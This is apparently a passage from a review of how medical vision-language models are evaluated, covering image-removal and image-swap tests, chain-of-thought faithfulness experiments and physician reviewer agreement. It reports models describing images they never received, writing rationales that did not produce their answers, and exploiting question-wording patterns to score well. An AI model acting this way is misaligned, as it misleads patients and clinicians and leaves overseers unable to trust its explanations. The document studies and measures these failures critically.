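GPT-4o's refusals are the exception among recent models. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, in 20 categories from medicine to street scenes, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a response as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

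Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might report a cancer without indicating that it had received no image.

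Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average across six sets of questions, three of them medical. This ratio should be interpreted with care because it includes answers that are right by chance. For example, one of the medical sets, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and random guessing gets 50% of those right. A model that scores 70% with the images would therefore keep about 71% of its score by guessing at random.

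The paper also gives raw counts for some of the tests, and they vary more than the averages suggest. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 877 (44%) correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept about two-thirds of its score. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 (38%) correctly without images and 77.8% with them, so it kept just under half. Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 40 percentage points, slightly more than the 38% it scored without them. This conflicts with the paper's general claim that image-free accuracy always exceeded the gain from images, perhaps because the counts and the averages come from different runs.

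Asadi and colleagues compared silently leaving out the image with telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should guess. Accuracy was lower with the added instruction on all three question sets they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher in 23 subjects and lower in 5 when the image was left out silently. The researchers suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had the image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they concede that they have not identified the mechanism. A more mundane explanation is that the word "guess" leads the model to work through the question less thoroughly. Under either explanation, announcing that the image is missing can make an image-removal test overstate how much the questions depend on images.

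A model can exploit some patterns in the text without remembering particular questions. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released a year before the question set existed, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. It must have learned regularities in how people or software wrote the questions and options. The result proves that these regularities exist, but not that general models use them without such training. The paper also found that naming the question set in the prompt raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they may.

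The paper proposes a filter called B-Clean to address this problem. The researchers run every candidate model without images, discard each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and compare the models on the rest. With GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models as candidates, 514 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions remained, as did 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a set about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

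That drop overstates how little the model uses the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, and the filter would remove all of those, including many that do test vision. The remaining questions are ones that every model got wrong from the text alone, so a model that relies partly on the text will do badly on them. The 15.4% score is below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores have no absolute meaning and use them only to rank the models that took part in the filtering. Those rankings changed on two of the three sets.

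### Swapping the image instead of removing it

A model may refuse to answer or change its approach when an image is missing. Replacing the image instead of removing it avoids this problem. In their fifth stress test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM items whose answers depended closely on visible features and replaced each image with one that matched a distractor. They kept the question and options the same, so that distractor became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

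The preprint interprets the falls as a sign that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. It also acknowledges that swapping the pictures may have changed the difficulty of the questions, since the new pictures varied in how clearly they showed the disease. Any case history left in the question would also still describe the original patient, so a careful doctor might hesitate to follow the new picture.

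The same results also suggest that GPT-5 used the image on some questions. It answered 83% of the original items correctly, so if it had ignored the picture and repeated its first answers, it could have scored at most 17% after the swap. It scored 52%. It must have answered both versions correctly on at least 35% of the items (83.3 + 51.7 − 100), and apart from random variation between runs, it could do so only by responding to the picture. The accuracy figures don't show how often GPT-5's wrong answers after the swap repeated its old answer and how often they were a third option, which would mean that it had responded to the change but misread the new image.

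In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) compared five image conditions: the real image, a uniform gray image, the real image cut into squares and scrambled, no image, and a similar-looking image with a different recorded answer. They tested versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 questions from four medical datasets. Two versions had extra training that rewarded correct answers, one on text questions and the other on questions with images. The last version, CORAL, was trained with an additional reward for changing its answer when the image changed.

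| Version | Real image | Gray | Scrambled | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Rewarded on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The measured benefit of the image depends heavily on what replaces it. For the original model, the image seems to add 22 points compared with no image and 13 compared with a gray square. For the version rewarded on image questions, the figures are 4 and 12. Testing only with gray squares would suggest that the two models depend on images about equally, while testing only without an image would suggest a wide gap.

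CORAL was more accurate than the original model, and the share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with the scrambled one was 6%, down from 14%. But it gave the same answer to both images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. Zafar and colleagues report this unfavorable result and call the training method an incomplete fix.

The researchers used the fifth condition, which swaps in a similar-looking image, in a larger run with 500 questions per set. The swap lowered the models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. At face value, the models' medical answers depended little on which patient's image they were given. Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers picked replacements. They required the new image to have a different recorded answer, but that answer was apparently to the new image's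 own question, not the one the model was asked. An X-ray labeled "no" for a fracture can still be a "yes" for an enlarged heart, so some swaps may have left the original answer correct.

*MediConfusion* (Sepehri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use the images by building its questions around pairs of them. The two images in a pair look clearly different to a medical expert, but the image encoders in vision-language models represent them similarly. Both images come with the same question and the same two options, and each option is correct for one image. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so a model that relies only on clues in the text gives the same answer twice and fails. Random guessing would score 25%, and every model tested did worse. Sepehri and colleagues chose pairs that encoders confuse, so this result describes a worst case for 2024 models and doesn't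 estimate how often a model misreads ordinary scans.

### How many correct answers might be guesses

GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 items correctly with the image and 66 without it. If it also answered all of those 66 correctly with the image, then 66 of the 116 correct answers, or 57%, did not need the image.

That assumption gives the highest possible share. The smallest overlap the totals allow between the two groups of correct answers is 7 questions (116 + 66 − 175), or 6% of the 116 answered correctly with the image. The preprint doesn't report the actual overlap. In the study by Zafar and colleagues, the original model got about a third of the questions it had answered correctly with a scrambled image wrong with the real one (14.0 of 43.8 points). If the same proportion held for the 66 questions GPT-5 got right without an image, it would also get 45 of them right with the image, and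 the share would be 39%. Results from a small open model on different questions are a weak guide to GPT-5, but they do suggest that the overlap is well short of complete.

A second approach asks how often the model guessed when it had the image. Let *v* be the probability that it reads the image and gets the answer from it, and *g* the probability that a guess is right. If it guesses whenever it fails to read the image, its accuracy is

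*A* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*g*.

With *A* = 0.6628 and *g* = 0.3771, the accuracy without images, this gives *v* = (*A* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) ≈ 0.46. GPT-5 would have read about 80 of the 175 images and guessed on the other 95. About 36 of those guesses would have been right, which is 31% of its 116 correct answers. (The resemblance to Jin and colleagues' hidden-flaw rate of 35.5% is a coincidence.)

The formula assumes that reading the image always produces the right answer. If reading produced the right answer only 90% of the time, the model would have to read more images to reach the same accuracy, so *v* would rise to about 0.55 and guesses would make up 26% of correct answers.

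The estimate also assumes that questions whose images GPT-5 can read are as easy to guess as the rest. If textbook images tend to come with options that make the answer obvious, GPT-5 could read the images for most of the guessable questions anyway, and the share of guesses falls, possibly to zero. If it can read only the images whose questions it couldn't have guessed, the share rises to 57%, the same maximum as before.

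The last assumption is that GPT-5 guesses equally well when it fails to read an image and when it has no image. A partial reading could help, since someone who can tell only that a lesion is a blister can rule out some of the options. At a guess rate of 50%, half of the correct answers would be guesses. A misread image could just as easily lead the model away from an answer it would have picked from the options alone. The 31% is therefore one possible figure consistent with the scores, and nobody has measured the true one.

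These calculations cannot identify which answers were guesses. If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the image was unnecessary for that question, but the model may still have used it when it was provided, as GPT-4V may have done with the glowing rash. A model that fails without the image and succeeds with it has not necessarily read the lesion either. It can fail without the image because it refuses to answer, and it can succeed with the image because it recognizes a published photograph and recalls the diagnosis.

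A more direct test of a single response is to change only the image. On the sclerosis item, a researcher could ask the question several times with each of three versions of the scan: the original, one with the calcium digitally removed, and one with the thickened membrane made to look normal. If GPT-4V chose sclerosis for all three, its answer probably came from the dialysis and infections in the history. If it changed its answer only when the membrane looked normal, it had used the scan but had still been wrong about the calcium.

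## Whether the written explanation shows how the answer was reached

Editing the sclerosis scan could show which parts of the image GPT-4V used, but not whether the sentence "no overt calcifications" affected the answer, since a model can write something false and then choose an option for other reasons. "Flawed reasoning" can mean either that the rationale is false of the image or that it didn't produce the answer. Faithfulness concerns only the second, so whether a rationale is true doesn't settle whether it is faithful.

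We don't know how GPT-4V reached its answer on that item, but four possible accounts show how truth and faithfulness can combine:

| Statement in the rationale | It helped produce the answer | It played no part |
|---|---|---|
| True: a thickened membrane encases the bowel | The model chose sclerosis because of the thickening | The model settled on sclerosis from the years of dialysis, then described the thickening that sclerosis usually causes |
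| False: no overt calcifications | The model ruled out calciphylaxis, a disease of calcium deposits in small blood vessels, because it had reported no calcium | The model chose sclerosis from the history and would have done so whatever it wrote about calcium |

The hardest of these flaws to detect is a true description that the model wrote to fit its answer. On the question about a rash under ultraviolet light, GPT-4V correctly wrote that the rash glowed coral red, but it had also given that color from memory in a separate run without the picture.

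Some papers use "faithful" to mean true. *S-Chain* (2025), on step-by-step reasoning about medical images, calls for reasoning that is faithful to the visual evidence it is supposed to describe. By that standard, a description written to fit an answer still counts as faithful if it happens to match the image.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates the difference with a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on multiple-choice exams but misdiagnose a patient whose condition shows only as a subtle finding in the heart tracing. If the student also writes plausible explanations, an examiner who reads only those may not notice the problem.

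### Changing the explanation and asking again

Faithfulness is not visible in the text of a rationale, so researchers test it by intervention:

1. They ask the model a question and save its rationale and answer.
2. They change one thing. They may cut the rationale short, insert an error, reword it or replace it with filler, or they may leave the text alone and change the image.
3. They have the model answer again with the changed material in place.
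4. They compare the two answers. If the answer changes more often than it does after a harmless rewording, it depended on whatever they changed.

The method comes from work on text alone. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. ("Chain of thought" is the usual term for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) The researchers cut each explanation short at successive sentences and made the model answer from what remained. Having the full explanation, rather than none, changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

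The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, which gives 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. On that problem, the model was clearly using what it had written. Replacing explanations with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no explanation, which suggests that explanations do more than give the model extra time to compute. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, possibly because they could answer more of the questions without writing anything down.

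A test result is harder to interpret when altering the explanation leaves the answer unchanged. The model may have reached its answer before writing the explanation, but Lanham and colleagues note that an explanation written afterward can still be accurate. Tests can also give conflicting results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes explanations that fail one test because they omit a hint planted in the question, and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the explanation counts as faithful under this second test.

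A result from clinical language models is similarly ambiguous. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed single steps from written reasoning and found that only about 10% of them affected the answer. Removing a step helped about as often as it hurt. These findings are consistent with reasoning written to justify an answer, but also with reasoning whose steps repeat each other, so that removing any one loses no information.

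### Using its own reasoning or deferring to supplied text

These tests are also harder to interpret for medical vision-language models, which tend to rely on text more than images. If a researcher edits a model's rationale and hands it back, a changed answer may mean that the model reasons from its rationale, or only that it follows any text a user supplies. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Position, Not Provenance*.

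The researchers tested two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. Their main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that have a fixed set of answers, nearly all yes or no. Each model wrote a rationale and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the rationale, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, and stated which answer the edited text implied. The researchers kept the cases where this implied answer differed from the model's answer with the unedited rationale. A model that used the edited text should switch to the implied answer, which is a stricter test than whether the answer changes at all.

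They gave the model the same edited text in two ways. In the first, they put it in a new prompt under the heading "Evidence" and told the model to answer only from that evidence. In the second, they inserted it into the model's own reply, where its reasoning would go, and let the model write only the answer. Text inserted this way has no label or visible author, so the model has no cue to treat it as somebody else's claim.

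In several controls using the "Evidence" prompt, the researchers reworded the rationale without changing any fact, replaced the image with a gray one, dropped the instruction to trust the text, and attributed the text to different sources. The table gives the share of answers that differed from those given when the unedited rationale was supplied in the same way.

| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
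|---|---|---|
| Reworded rationale, no facts changed | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited rationale, told to trust it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| Same, with a gray image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited rationale, not told to trust it | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Same, as "a senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| Same, as "a medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| Same, as "your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| Edited rationale inserted into the model's reply | 76.2% | 61.6% |

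Deference explains part of MedGemma's behavior. Without the instruction to trust the text, its rate fell by 9 points, about a sixth of the original effect, and it followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student. LLaVA-Med showed neither pattern. Its answers changed least when the prompt described the text as its own earlier finding, and most when the same text appeared in its own reply. Telling a model that it wrote the text therefore doesn't have the same effect as putting the text where its reasoning would be.

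With the text inserted, LLaVA-Med moved to the implied answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. This shows that the answer usually follows the rationale when the two conflict. Bhowal and colleagues go further than the experiment allows when they conclude that someone who reads such a model's reasoning is "reading the thing that produced the answer". In an ordinary run, the rationale and the answer agree, and both may come from the same early processing of the image or the question.

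The rationales were also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and some nearly stated the answer. One was "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" gives the model the opposite answer. If a model wrote several paragraphs of reasoning before choosing among five diagnoses, its choice might depend much less on any one sentence.

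Two other results suggest that MedGemma's answers did not come from the written text alone. Its edited-text rate was 12 points lower with the real image than with the gray one, so the image still had some influence after the rationale was in place. When the researchers told it to answer only from its own unedited rationale, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%, with 61 right answers lost and 14 gained. Either the rationale had left out something that supported the lost answers, or the new prompt itself disrupted them.

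The models were least responsive to edits that changed which side of the body a finding was on. With the text inserted, LLaVA-Med switched to the implied answer in 17% of 29 such cases and MedGemma in 47% of 38, compared with 86% and 74% when the edit changed whether a finding was present. These samples are small, but GPT-4o-mini had judged that the side determined the answer in every case. In the Tokyo radiology study, GPT-5.1 put an ovarian cyst on the wrong side and still chose the right diagnosis. That error may not have affected its choice, although results from two small models are weak evidence about GPT-5.1.

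Bhowal and colleagues built a step to check whether the original rationales described the images accurately, but left it out of this run because the model that would do the checking needed its own validation. The study therefore measures only whether the models used the rationales they wrote, so a model could score 100% while describing every image wrongly.

### Testing whether the description came from the image

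Other experiments test how changing the image affects the model's statements. For *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers digitally erased findings from medical images and questioned nine leading models about them. The models' answers still described 41% to 62% of the erased findings as present. Some erasures may have left traces of the disease, so the paper recommends that people check them, but the rate was still 45% on colonoscopy images that human readers had validated.

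If a model reports a polyp both in the original image and in a copy with the polyp edited out, a reviewer would approve the first report because it is true, but that report isn't evidence that the model detected the polyp.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to each phrase in a response. A program locates the region a phrase refers to, disrupts it while leaving the rest of the image mostly intact, and reruns the model on the same question. The method needs no correct answer or reference report, so it could run on questions that no expert has graded. But it depends on finding the right region, and if the program finds none, it disrupts the whole image.

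The two meanings of flawed reasoning also get mixed up in the measurements. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines a "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" as the share of responses that make claims about the image but whose answer stays the same when the image is replaced with a blank or shuffled one. For a model trained with rewards on image questions, the rate ranged from 31% to 55% across question sets. The calculation doesn't check whether the claims match the image. A response that correctly describes a fracture and answers "yes" would count as hallucinated if the model also answered "yes" when given a blank image. The rate is useful evidence that answers don't depend on images, but it doesn't measure false descriptions.

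Questioning a model requires no such tools, but in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), how firmly the model held an answer did not indicate whether it had used an image. The study used 60 items from the Italian state medical exam, with either the real image or a blank one. When the researchers expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, although it might be expected to abandon answers more easily without the evidence. When they claimed a consensus for another answer, it abandoned its answer almost every time in both conditions. The model did sometimes report that evidence was missing, pointing out the blank image on 35 of the 60 items.

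### The reasoning audit in *The Illusion of Readiness*

The sixth and last stress test by Gu and colleagues examined explanations directly. They asked the models to think step by step on about 100 questions from the NEJM quiz and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. They also varied how much o3 reasoned on another set of medical image questions, and more reasoning brought only minor improvements. With so few questions, small changes could be due to chance. Models such as o3 and GPT-5 also reason internally before they reply, so they still reason when asked for only an answer.

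The researchers then read explanations from several tasks and describe three patterns:

- **Right answer, wrong logic.** The model chooses correctly but justifies the choice with false statements, such as features that are not in the image.
- **Reinforced misreading.** The model misreads the image at the start, and the later steps build on the mistake instead of correcting it.
- **Uninformative steps.** The model describes regions of the image in an orderly way, but the descriptions don't consistently lead it to the right answer.

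Their illustrated cases follow a slightly different scheme. They include a "confident but false heuristic", in which the model applies a plausible association that is wrong for that case.

The preprint gives examples of these patterns but doesn't state how often each occurred, how many explanations the researchers read or how they chose them. The audit therefore can't show whether wrong logic accompanies 5% of right answers or half of them. It also relies on reading alone, which can reveal a false feature in an explanation but can't establish that steps were "uninformative". That is a claim about the steps' effect on the answer, and testing it would require removing them.

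In some of the preprint's examples, though, the researchers told GPT-5 to give only its chosen option and asked for its reasons afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. At best, it accurately reconstructs how GPT-5 reached the answer, and it can't do that where GPT-5 described visual evidence for a question that came without an image.

### How asking for a description can change the answer

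When a model describes an image before answering, the description becomes part of the input it uses to choose an answer. An accurate description can make a faint finding easier to use in later steps, but a false one can lead the model to an answer that the image alone would not have supported.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared step-by-step prompts with direct prompts on seven models and five sets of medical image questions. With step-by-step prompts, average accuracy fell for all seven models, including by 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast, 5.1 for Gemini-3-Flash and 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. The format may account for part of the loss, since the direct prompt asked for a single word or phrase and the step-by-step prompt asked for a long reply with the final answer in a box.

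The researchers attribute the losses mainly to poor perception, which they tested by supplying better descriptions. On one set of questions, a description from a stronger model raised Qwen3-VL's step-by-step accuracy from 66.2% to 81.2% and its direct accuracy from 71.9% to 82.0%. Wrong descriptions and wrongly marked regions lowered step-by-step accuracy. So the models did use the descriptions, and the quality of the description mattered more when they reasoned at length. However, some of the supplied descriptions may have come close to revealing the answer.

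A prompt can get models to mention misleading cues more often without making their answers more accurate. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary images with cues, such as marks or a written hint, that endorsed a wrong option. The prompt asked models to list the visual evidence first and to mention any cues. On 40 scenes of colored shapes, Qwen2.5-VL chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times with or without this request, but the number of these errors in which it mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0. On 65 recolored photographs, the request raised the error rate from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

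Jin and colleagues' prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image before answering. This gave the physicians something to check, but it may also have changed some of the answers. A false description could have turned a right answer into a wrong one, which would lower the count of correct answers with flawed reasoning, or led to a right answer by luck, which would raise it. The 35.5% rate therefore applies to GPT-4V under that prompt, and the rate could be higher or lower for a model that answers first and explains on request.

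### What a physician can tell from the page

A physician can establish that GPT-4V's statement about calcifications is false, but not that the model relied on it. Even a rationale that is correct in every detail doesn't show that the model used the image. The experiments with erased findings suggest that such a rationale may come from the case history and what the model has learned about how the disease usually looks.

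To test whether a particular false statement affected the answer, a researcher could supplement the review by rerunning the model with that statement changed. On the sclerosis item, GPT-4V would answer several times after its original description and several times after a version changed only to report extensive calcification. If it chose sclerosis equally often with both descriptions, its answer did not depend on what the text reported about calcium. Also removing the thickened membrane from the description would test whether the true part of the rationale affected the answer.

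GPT-4V's weights are not public, so outsiders would probably have to put the edited description in a prompt instead of inserting it into the model's reply. With LLaVA-Med, this change alone reduced the share of changed answers from 76% to 36%. If GPT-4V still chose sclerosis in such a test, that would be only weak evidence that its mistake about the calcium had not affected its answer.

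## How reliable expert reviewers are, and what can stand in for them

In the main analysis by Jin and colleagues, one physician from the relevant specialty marked each response. Whether a response counts as flawed therefore depends on one person's judgment, and a second physician might have marked GPT-4V's description of the sclerosis scan differently. GPT-4V answered 169 of the 207 questions correctly. The physicians judged that 27.2% of those correct answers came with a flawed image description, 8.9% with flawed medical knowledge and 12.4% with flawed reasoning.

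### Agreement between two physicians

To see how much the marks depend on the marker, Jin and colleagues had a second physician mark the 34 internal medicine cases. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many cases as before but picked them at random. In this invented example, two raters sort 34 image descriptions into sound and flawed:

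| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Rater A: flawed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 34 |

They agree on 26 of 34 cases, or 76%. They would agree on 56% by chance, so kappa is (0.765 − 0.562)/(1 − 0.562) ≈ 0.46.

The real kappa for image descriptions was 0.470, close to the value in this example, although the physicians chose among three labels instead of two. Kappa was 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. The physicians therefore agreed least on image descriptions, the part of the rationale where the main review found the most flaws.

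Disagreement at this level of kappa affects individual verdicts more than the overall rate. In the example, each rater flags 32% of the descriptions as flawed, but only 7 of the 15 descriptions flagged by at least one rater are flagged by both. Counting only flaws that both raters flag would give a rate of 21%, and counting those that either rater flags would give 44%.

Kappa can also be low because one label is rare, even when raters agree on most cases, as *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) points out about its own data. Rarity probably doesn't explain the low kappa for image descriptions, since flaws were more common there than in the other two parts, at least across all 207 questions. The small sample might explain it. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa in the example is about 0.14 to 0.79, so the differences between the three real kappas could be due to chance.

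The two physicians also disagreed about the diagnoses. When they answered the 34 questions themselves without outside resources, the kappa between their answers was 0.523.

### Why better physicians may have found more flaws

The nine physicians' own accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.917 with the share of hidden flaws they found. The obvious explanation is that physicians who know more notice more errors. If so, weaker reviewers missed flaws that a stronger one would have caught, and 35.5% is an underestimate.

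Nine data points are few, but chance is not a good explanation for a correlation this high. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a physician's two ranks. With *n* = 9 and no ties, a correlation of 0.917 means that the squared differences add up to 10. Random rankings would give 120 on average. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.63 to 0.98. The bigger problem is that the nine physicians differed in much more than skill, and nine points can't separate the possible causes.

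Differences between the specialties' questions could also explain this pattern. The number of cases ranged from 13 each in neurology and cardiology to 34 in dermatology. If dermatologists find the skin photographs easy but GPT-4V describes them badly, dermatology would rank high on both measures even if the dermatologist was no better at reviewing than the others.

Easy questions could also produce the correlation through arithmetic, because only correct answers can have hidden flaws. If the share of hidden flaws is calculated from all the questions in a specialty, not just the correct answers, then a specialty with easy questions has more responses that could have a hidden flaw. Easy questions would also raise the physician's accuracy.

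A third possible explanation is that some physicians mark more strictly than others. One of the nine found no hidden flaws, perhaps because they marked leniently or because GPT-4V did well in their specialty. A careful physician may answer more questions correctly and also mark more strictly, reporting some flaws that a colleague might dismiss as trivial.

The large effect of skill is also odd, because the physicians could read the official explanation as they marked, which should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak reviewers. Perhaps it didn't because the explanations leave out so much of what the images show.

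Researchers could test these accounts by planting errors in some responses, such as moving a lesion to the wrong side, and giving the same set of responses to several physicians in one specialty. They could then measure each physician's skill by the share of planted errors the physician finds, and strictness by the share of sound descriptions the physician flags.

### What the official answer does to a review

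There is a good case for showing reviewers the official answer. Without outside resources, the physicians got 46 of the 207 questions wrong, and GPT-4V got 36 of those 46 right, about a fifth of its 169 correct answers. On those 36, a reviewer without the official answer might have started out believing the model was wrong. With books and internet searches, the physicians reached 95.2% accuracy, so looking things up would have prevented most, but not all, of their mistakes.

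Jin and colleagues also had the physicians answer each question before reviewing GPT-4V's response, so they had studied the image at least once without the official explanation.

People judge the same reasoning differently once they know how a case turned out. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a patient and to list the cognitive biases they noticed. The physicians listed 1.75 biases on average when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They also barely agreed on which biases were present, with kappas between 0.000 and 0.044. This is a reason to be cautious about error types that require a reviewer to judge how someone was thinking, such as premature closure in the radiology taxonomy by Datta and colleagues, because they are harder to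 check than a claim about calcium on a scan.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to a hidden flaw. In the study, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors read six case descriptions in which the trainee failed to consider a plausible alternative diagnosis. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered on antibiotics, and others that the patient got worse because of an undetected clot. Across the six cases, the average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 6 is a pass. Writing feedback gave the supervisors a chance to reflect, but their grades were no different afterward.

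If physicians treat a model the same way, they will overlook some errors because they know the answer is right, and the true rate of hidden flaws will be higher than the reported one. The effect may be smaller in the GPT-4V review because physicians marked three separate sections against written criteria, whereas the supervisors gave one overall grade.

With images, knowing the answer can make a reviewer harsher. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016), 12 radiologists read 40 chest images, half of them abnormal. Two weeks later, they unknowingly read the same images again, after the researchers told them that every patient had a lung tumor diagnosed six months later and named the lobe it was in. The radiologists found more of the real nodules, but they also reported more false ones inside the named lobe and fewer outside it.

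Like the name of the lobe, the official explanation of the sclerosis item tells a reviewer what to look for, so the calcium may have seemed more obvious than it would otherwise have been. A reviewer may also accept a model's report of a faint finding without being able to see it, because the official explanation mentions it. Hindsight could therefore raise or lower the flaw rate, and nobody has measured its net effect on reviews of model explanations.

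Warning reviewers about hindsight bias might reduce it. In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (Chen, Littlefair and colleagues, 2020), 16 radiologists sharpened blurred chest images until they could see a nodule, then blurred them again until it disappeared. Once they knew where the nodule was, it tended to disappear at a different level of blur from the one at which they had found it. The difference varied with how faint the nodule was but did not depend on the radiologists' experience. After the researchers explained the bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant. Practice may account for part of that improvement, because the radiologists were doing the task for the second time.

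Reviewers could also mark each response twice, first comparing the description with the image alone, then reading the official explanation and recording any changes to their marks. The first marks would be free of hindsight, like those of the ophthalmologists in the study by Yin and colleagues, who did not know the true diagnosis. The second would draw on expertise the reviewers lack, and the difference would show how much the explanation affects their marks.

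### How reviewer error shifts the flaw rate

Two numbers describe a reviewer's errors. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the probability that the reviewer flags a description that really is flawed, and specificity (*Sp*) is the probability that the reviewer passes one that is sound. If the true flaw rate is *θ*, the reviewer will on average flag a share

*p* = *θ* · *Se* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*).

The first term covers the flaws the reviewer catches and the second the false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

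*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade other models, and it works equally well for physician reviewers.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of the physicians who reviewed GPT-4V, so the values in the following table are invented. Each row starts from the 46 of 169 correct answers (27.2%) that had a flagged image description.

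| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flaw rate | Real flaws caught | False alarms | Flaws missed | Kappa between two such reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 24.6% | 33 | 13 | 8 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 40.4% | 41 | 5 | 27 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.4% | 5 | 41 | 1 | 0.07 |

The same 46 flags could therefore come from a model that misdescribes a quarter of the images or from one that misdescribes two-fifths. Specificity matters so much when most descriptions are sound because even a reviewer who misses almost nothing can then produce mostly false alarms, as the last row shows.

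The last column uses the fact that if two reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity and make their errors independently, their kappa is

κ = *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This lets us use the second physician's marks to narrow the range for the true rate of flawed descriptions. With a kappa of 0.470 and an observed rate of 27.2%, the true rate must be between about 15% and 44%. If it is 15%, the reviewers catch every flaw but also flag 14% of the sound descriptions. If it is 44%, they never flag a sound description but catch only 61% of the flaws.

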